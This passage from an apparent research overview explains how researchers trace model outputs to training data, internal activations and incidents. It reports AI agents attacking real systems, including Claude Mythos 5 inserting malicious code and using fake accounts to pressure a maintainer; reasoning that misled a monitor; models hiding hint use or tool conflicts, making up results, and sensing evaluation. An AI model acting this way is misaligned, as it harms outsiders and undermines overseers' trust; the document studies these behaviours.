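Every document needs its own gradient as well. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and used only the MLP weights. One of their shortcuts was to preselect documents that share words with the output, which can miss connections like the one to Hal.

A document's gradient doesn't depend on which token we want to explain, so an operator could compute it once and reuse it. But a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses each gradient to the directions that matter most for influence scores and stores little more than a plus or minus sign for each direction. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this cuts the storage per example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. In GPT-2,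 where retraining was feasible, the method used 384 KB per example and predicted the results of retraining nearly as well as K-FAC did with full gradients of 162 MB.

Even at this size, covering all the training data would take a lot of computing time and storage. Compressing one example for the 32-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of a second on a recent GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need about 25 years to compress the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, and the compressed data would fill roughly 370 terabytes. Heo and colleagues worked with fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples used to adapt a model after its main training.

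### What the original run has to supply

The document gradients can wait in storage, but the token's gradient has to come from the input that produced the token. For each weight matrix, it is a sum over positions of

layer's input at that position × gradient at the layer's output

As with other gradients, this takes either a rerun or a backward pass through saved activations.

Some methods could work from a smaller record. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares training examples with an output using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response, both from one layer. The hidden state could come straight from a record, and the gradient needs a backward pass only through the layers above it.

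Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mostly harmless examples, among which they planted a small set that taught a harmful behaviour. At least 99% of their method's top 10 examples came from the planted set. The best alternative method reached 90% to 98% when the planted examples were openly harmful, but no more than 24% when they taught a hidden trigger. But planted examples tend to resemble each other and the output, so a method can find them by similarity without measuring how much the model depended on them.

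Other methods require more new computation than a rerun. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tests how training on the output would affect the model's loss on its training data. It trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the copies. To test the ranking, the researchers gave the original model one further training step on the top 10 passages. For models trained on Wikipedia text, this changed the output's likelihood by 78% on average, compared with 57% for passages chosen by BM25 and 9% for random ones. But the score ignores the direction of the change, so a top passage may have made the output less likely.

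### Which words in a document matter

A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, so its influence on "Austin" can be split in the same way:

influence of a document = sum over its tokens of (token of interest's gradient · inverse curvature · gradient at that position)

The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) can make this split for three methods, including EK-FAC, but not for every method. As with splits of a prompt, a word's share doesn't measure the effect of deleting that word.

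In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such splits to find out why influence methods miss relevant documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. They asked a question with a one-token answer and checked how many of the relevant documents each method ranked at the top.

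Standard methods did poorly when several documents taught the same fact. As the number of such documents rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and to almost zero when irrelevant documents worded like the question were added. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

Part of the problem is the loss. The gradient at each training token includes a factor of

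1 − probability the model gave that token

If the trained model predicts the key word in a document with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01, and the word contributes almost nothing to the score even though it states the fact. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by using the log-odds of each token instead of its log-probability. They also count only the 10 highest-scoring tokens in a document, so that hundreds of irrelevant words can't outweigh a few important ones. In one test of the simplest method, which compares gradients, the share of relevant documents found was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top tokens, 0.35 with only the log-odds, and 1.00 with both.

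The factor affects the ranking of documents only on the training side, because for the token we want to explain, it scales every document's score by the same amount.

The new loss also helped on an existing set of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 46% with the improved EK-FAC and 30% with the standard version. With TRAK, the drop rose from 8% to 40%. These tests used models fine-tuned for a single task, and it is less clear how much the changes would help with pretraining data.

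### Whether influential examples contain the relevant information

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models similar to GPT-2, trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each question, they counted how many of the 10 most influential sentences came from the removed group, using a foil as described above.

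| What the removed sentences contained | Highest share of the top 10, any influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Certain question forms, or words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on the question forms, and did worse on everything else.

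Low scores don't necessarily mean the method was wrong. Of the top-ranked sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Repeated mentions of Paris could make the model more likely to write "Paris" in general, which would help it answer correctly without teaching it the fact. Other results do look like errors. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, apparently because the method scales all gradients to the same length, so a single name counts for more in a very short text.

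Learning from indirect evidence is also common in grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 models with different sentences removed to study 15 grammatical patterns. One pattern is the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each pattern, they set aside sentences that contained it directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data. One of those 60,000 sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

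Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and every starting model. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The total drop was also larger than that from removing sentences chosen by BM25 or, for the five patterns with enough data, 60,000 direct examples. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's.

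This is the strongest evidence here that influence functions can identify data a model depended on. However, the models had only 67 million parameters, and the test removed tens of thousands of sentences at once. Dai and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. It therefore can't justify a claim that one particular sentence caused a particular token.

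### When removing the examples changes little

Results for larger models are less encouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that taught four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to decline unanswerable questions. They took the top and bottom 2.5% of examples, ranked by influence, then deleted them or doubled their weight and retrained. The effects were inconsistent, no better than those from changing random examples, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

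Rewriting the same examples worked much better than deleting them. The model declined more often when the researchers kept the questions but changed the answers to refusals, and less often when they changed the answers to ordinary ones. The table compares deletion and rewriting in a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, using scores from one safety test where higher means safer.

| Change to the training data | Influential examples | Random examples |
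|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete the examples | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The influential examples here are those that supposedly encouraged refusal. Rewriting them had a larger effect than rewriting random examples, so the ranking contained useful information. But rewriting tests what the model would have learned if those examples had taught the opposite. Deleting them, which tests whether the model would have produced the same token without them, had hardly any effect.

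Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem with seven behaviors of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tried several ways to choose which training examples to delete. One behavior was telling users "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained that kind of phrase, yet deleting the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't make the model use it less. Across the seven behaviors, deleting 10% or 25% of the examples rarely worked better than deleting the same number at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

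They also ran a control experiment with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which lead models to give harmful answers on other topics, with 6,000 harmless examples. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
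| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Removing data can eliminate a behaviour if that data is the behaviour's only source. EK-FAC did only slightly better than chance, while a language model that simply read the examples did best.

One explanation for the failures is redundancy. Suppose 100 documents say that Austin is the capital of Texas, and any 10 would be enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document, or even 50, would change almost nothing, but removing all 100 might change the answer. This is the same overdetermination described earlier for attention heads, on a much larger scale. An influence score estimates the effect of a small change in one document's weight, so adding up the scores of 100 documents can badly underestimate their combined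 effect.

Redundancy is hard to eliminate, even deliberately. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a given fact, and often sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%.

Alternatively, the model may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee found that training on only coding problems produced most of the same habits. They suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's habits and that fine-tuning switched it into that role. If so, the examples responsible for a phrase could come from an earlier stage of training that nobody searched.

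Retraining is also an imperfect test, because two runs on identical data can differ in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting difference between the models may be larger than the effect of a single document. Dai and colleagues kept both the starting weights and the order the same in each comparison. Few people could do this for a large commercial model, so they usually can't test directly whether one document caused one token.

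### Tokens learned from rewards

Some tokens owe more to reinforcement learning than to any document. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. The training examples are then the model's own responses. (The reward signal behind the word "goblin", covered in a later section, is a real case.)

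*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the training responses that led a model to produce a known token. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 10 examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the token string "QZXBT". During reinforcement learning, some responses containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the boosted responses reduced how often the model gave "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of random responses had no effect, so the boosted responses did make the model give "QZXBT" more often.

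The attribution methods mostly found the training steps at which the model learned a lot, whether or not what it learned involved "QZXBT". They found the boosted responses four to five times as often as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone did about as well, and it matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. Among the steps with large gradients, the methods did no better than chance at finding the boosted responses.

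Single tokens gave more promising results. Nautiyal compared the gradient for "QZXBT" with a target computed where the string appeared in real responses. The two pointed partly in the same direction in all three runs, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30. When the target instead came from "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Computing a token's gradient in the exact text where the model wrote it is therefore a safer way to trace the token to its training data, but this requires a saved copy of that text.

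## What the model's own explanation is worth

Searching training data or computing gradients takes special tools, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it wrote a particular word. The model generates its answer like any other text, so a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the word. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models sometimes correctly reported facts about their internal states but failed more often than they succeeded. A method introduced in 2026 translates a saved activation into English instead of asking the model. The translation describes what the activation contains but may not show what caused the token.

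### What happens when we ask

To ask why a model wrote "Alice", we add a question to the end of the conversation, and the model runs new forward passes on the longer text. Activations at each position don't depend on later text, so adding the question leaves the earlier activations unchanged, apart from rounding. The model can attend to those earlier positions while it writes its reply, so it can access some information about the original computation.

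But the model can also work out a plausible reason from the text alone, as any reader could. If it says it wrote "Alice" because Bob already had the drink, we can't tell from the reply whether it used its earlier activations or only the text. The earlier activations also don't contain the sampling noise, so a model that wrote "Bob" only because of the random draw may still give a reason for preferring "Bob".

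### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph for "95" shows something else, with two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size:** features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
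- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers first found these paths with the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". They then traced "95" in the conversation and found the same features, so being asked by a person hadn't made the model switch to carrying.

An intervention supports the last-digit path. Haiku uses the same "6 plus 9" feature when it adds 36 to 1959 to work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. An attribution graph leaves a lot out, so it can't strictly rule out a carrying step, but the model's account doesn't mention the rough estimate.

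Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to add through whatever weight changes made its answers right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. Its account of carrying the 1 is a good argument that 95 is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at 95.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Nobody can usually check what a model says about its internal state, because nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets around this by creating a known state:

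1. Record the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector that represents dust.
2. Add this vector to the residual stream while the model answers a new prompt, which explains that researchers may inject thoughts and asks whether it detects one.
3. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it has written the word, and then names the concept correctly.

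The third step rules out cases where the model notices the concept by reading its own output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards agreement.

The model failed most trials, some in odd ways. In one, it denied detecting the planted thought, "ocean", and added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that even when the model succeeded, it may have invented the other details, such as how intense the thought felt.

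Another of these experiments is closer to asking a model why it wrote a token. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When they also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. But the second answer was also false, since the researchers had supplied the word both times.

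Tests on open models gave similar results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports substantial detection in a Qwen and a Llama model, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but the models often named the wrong concept after detecting an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts earlier in the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected only 0.3% of them by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial can also be a poor guide to what its activations contain. The residual stream showed signs of detection even when the model wrote that it had noticed nothing, and these signs weakened in the last layers.

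In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether such models detect injections at all, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would pass the same test. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

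A typical token isn't caused by an injected anomaly, so even a model that detected every injection might be unable to identify which of its many normal activations led to "Alice".

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own computation, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three tasks: describing what features encode, predicting the causal structure of internal activations, and identifying which input tokens influenced an output. Tens of thousands of training examples were enough for the models to handle new cases to some extent. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models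 have some access to their own workings that other models lack.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in ordinary conversations and didn't find it. They built a system that spots unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

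They then trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved considerably, including on a type of test they hadn't been trained on. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without access to the Qwen models' internals. In a separate comparison, a Llama and a Qwen model, both with 8 billion parameters, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. The two studies may disagree partly because two of the tasks set by Li and Guo's team concern internal activations, which an outsider can't see in the text.

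Yes-or-no predictions are also easier than explanations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write out the causes of their behaviour, the larger one's accuracy at saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other conversations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

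### Whether written reasoning mentions the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is part of the input for every token of the answer, so it can help cause those tokens, while an explanation written afterwards can't. Anyone who saved the reasoning can read it without rerunning the model.

The usual test of whether a model's explanation is faithful adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B, researchers check whether its text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies this test to 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B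 to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gives separate figures for the three models with the largest gaps:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who kept only these models' final answers would nearly always miss the hint. The full reasoning is much more informative, but a mention of the hint doesn't prove that it affected the answer. The count of 10,506 includes any wrong answer that matched the hint, and a model might have given some of those answers without it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may also mention a hint only when checking an answer it has already reached.

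The same work argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then settle the answer. The written steps would be real causes of the answer, but they would omit the first cause, the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such hidden effects by resampling the reasoning from different points.

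### Translating an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the model's earlier layers. It reads the description and tries to predict the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, as measured by

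variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text that led up to each activation.

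An NLA can work from a single saved activation, which takes about 16 KB in the earlier 80-layer example. The original model doesn't have to run again, but the verbalizer has to generate around 500 tokens for each activation. Someone also has to train an NLA for that model and layer. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two advantages in using the verbalizer instead of asking the model a question afterwards. A later question lets the model combine clues that it hadn't combined when it wrote the token, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. The verbalizer is given only one activation, so it should be less able to draw new conclusions.

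### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve a simple sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active on the original problem.

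The explanation is probably right, but an NLA may not have been necessary to find it. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, gave them no internal data, and asked for possible causes. The first guess matched the NLA's explanation in all 20 attempts.

Descriptions are more useful when the text itself reveals less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response, looking for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Nobody can check what the model actually believed, but the rate of these signs rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested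 and fell when they weakened it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested cases with known answers. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the made-up text contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-positive rate was about 1% on transcripts where the model hadn't made anything up. The same model guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model couldn't readily report.

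### How a description can be wrong

NLAs often invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, and a false claim about what the model was planning is much harder to catch.

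Even when its reconstruction score is good, a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at classifying what kind of activation it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its central objection.

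The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the score. The verbalizer might also merely reproduce the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against this from tests on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

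More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to answer mathematics problems immediately, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method of solution. The descriptions did so less often later in training than early on, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

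### What an activation encodes and what caused the token

Even an accurate description may not explain the token. The verbalizer receives one vector, from one layer and position. That vector doesn't show which earlier components produced it or which parts of it the later layers used. Even if a description of the last position before "Austin" mentions Texas, the model may have relied on the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

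Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, first from the conversation alone and then with NLA descriptions of up to 32 positions per request. The descriptions didn't improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that read activations. The NLA text usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases had text stating that one caused the other.

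Bazzani and Mossing reached a similar result with misleading hints. They asked another model to use the NLA descriptions to distinguish wrong answers that disappeared without the hint from wrong answers that remained. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

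Researchers can still use a description to design an experiment. For the couplet ending in "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice in the description of the line break before the second line. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Opus 4.6's activations at that point. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is evidence that the planned word influenced the line.

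## How developers traced odd outputs in practice

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the prompts themselves. Developers investigating a real failure usually start with a complaint or a stored log, and they may not have the text that led to the odd output. In three investigations from 2025 and 2026, developers worked from release dates, word counts and replays of edited transcripts. These methods can explain why a kind of output became common, but none of the investigations traced a single token through the network.

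### Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers

In late August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to a misconfiguration that the company deployed on August 25 to the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context, such as the Thai greeting "สวัสดี". The same fault could also produce obvious syntax errors in code.

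At almost the same time, an update to the code that selects tokens triggered a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Both faults changed which tokens appeared, but in different ways:

| | Server misconfiguration | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability | The search for the likeliest tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones |
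| Models affected | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| When Anthropic reversed the change | September 2 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

A separate routing error had been sending some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers since August 5. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers. With all three faults active, users reported different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports didn't point to a single cause.

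### Why the compiler fault was hard to reproduce

Before drawing a token, Claude's software discards the least likely candidates, typically keeping enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Ranking the tokens to do this is complicated because the calculation runs across many chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens quickly and should make mistakes only among unlikely ones. The compiler fault sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

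A workaround for an older problem had been hiding this fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token occasionally disappeared at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, and the two kinds of operation could rank different tokens first. For example, probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4004 are different in 32 bits, but both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that Claude used. In August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in approximate top-k.

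The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. (Batch size affects correct software too, but usually only in the last digits of a logit.) The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so trying to inspect a failure could change the result. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A normal answer in a rerun was therefore weak evidence that the original answer had been free of the fault.

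The engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that reran one operation rather than a user's conversation. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there too as a precaution. They also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The company's routine tests had also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and plans to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

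The investigation explained a pattern, but its findings can also help trace a single token if someone recorded the date, model and platform. A Thai word in an English answer from Opus 4.1 on August 26 probably came from the misconfiguration if the request went through Anthropic's own service. The same word on Amazon's platform must have had another cause, because the misconfiguration didn't affect other companies' platforms. A syntax error on the same day would be harder to trace, since models also make such errors when the servers work properly.

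Saved activations could narrow the cause down further. Suppose the software logged a high probability for the Thai word, but calculating it from the saved final vector and the model's weights gives a very low one. The error must then have arisen after the last layer, so studying attention heads or training data would not explain the word.

### The word "goblin" in OpenAI's models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

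The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and most of the mentions came from users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This setting added an instruction to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

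The instruction explained part of this, but mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with either word.

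Some tasks might both call for goblins and tend to get high scores, so it is useful to compare responses to the same task. But a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra reward came from the word itself. Someone could test this by replacing the word and scoring the response again, which would require rerunning the scoring system but not the language model.

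The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training in responses with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. Later training could then reinforce it, because the company used some of the model's own responses as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

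Mentions of creature words fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality and began training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. So once training had spread the habit, it could appear without the personality's instruction. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the reward. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect, because it comes from counts and scores rather than from retraining or influence functions.

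This investigation is even weaker evidence about the cause of any single "goblin" than the Claude postmortem is about a single Thai word. A rise of 175% means 275 mentions for every 100 before GPT-5.1. If nothing else had changed, about 64% of the later mentions were extra, and the rest would have appeared anyway. Nothing in the word shows which group it belongs to. If a user asked for a story about goblins, the prompt is enough to explain the word. If the model called a software bug a "little goblin", the habit it learned in training is a more likely cause, but an earlier model might have written the same thing.

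To investigate further, we would need the exact text before the word. We could then remove the Nerdy instruction and measure how far the probability of "goblin" fell, which would test the instruction's effect. Testing the reward's effect would require a second model trained without that reward. Both tests require new forward passes, and neither would show how the random draw affected the choice of word.

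### Replaying agents' attacks with changed details

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration gave them access.

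The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

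These investigators had full transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, unlike the engineers who looked into the Thai characters. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. When separate copies of Mythos 5 read each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

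The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor that reads saved transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

To find out what drove the attacks, Anthropic cut the transcripts off near the harmful actions, changed a detail, and let the model continue many times. In the longer replays, another model simulated the responses of outside systems, so nothing reached the real internet.

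| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the network was real | No significant change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Never continued the attack by the original route |
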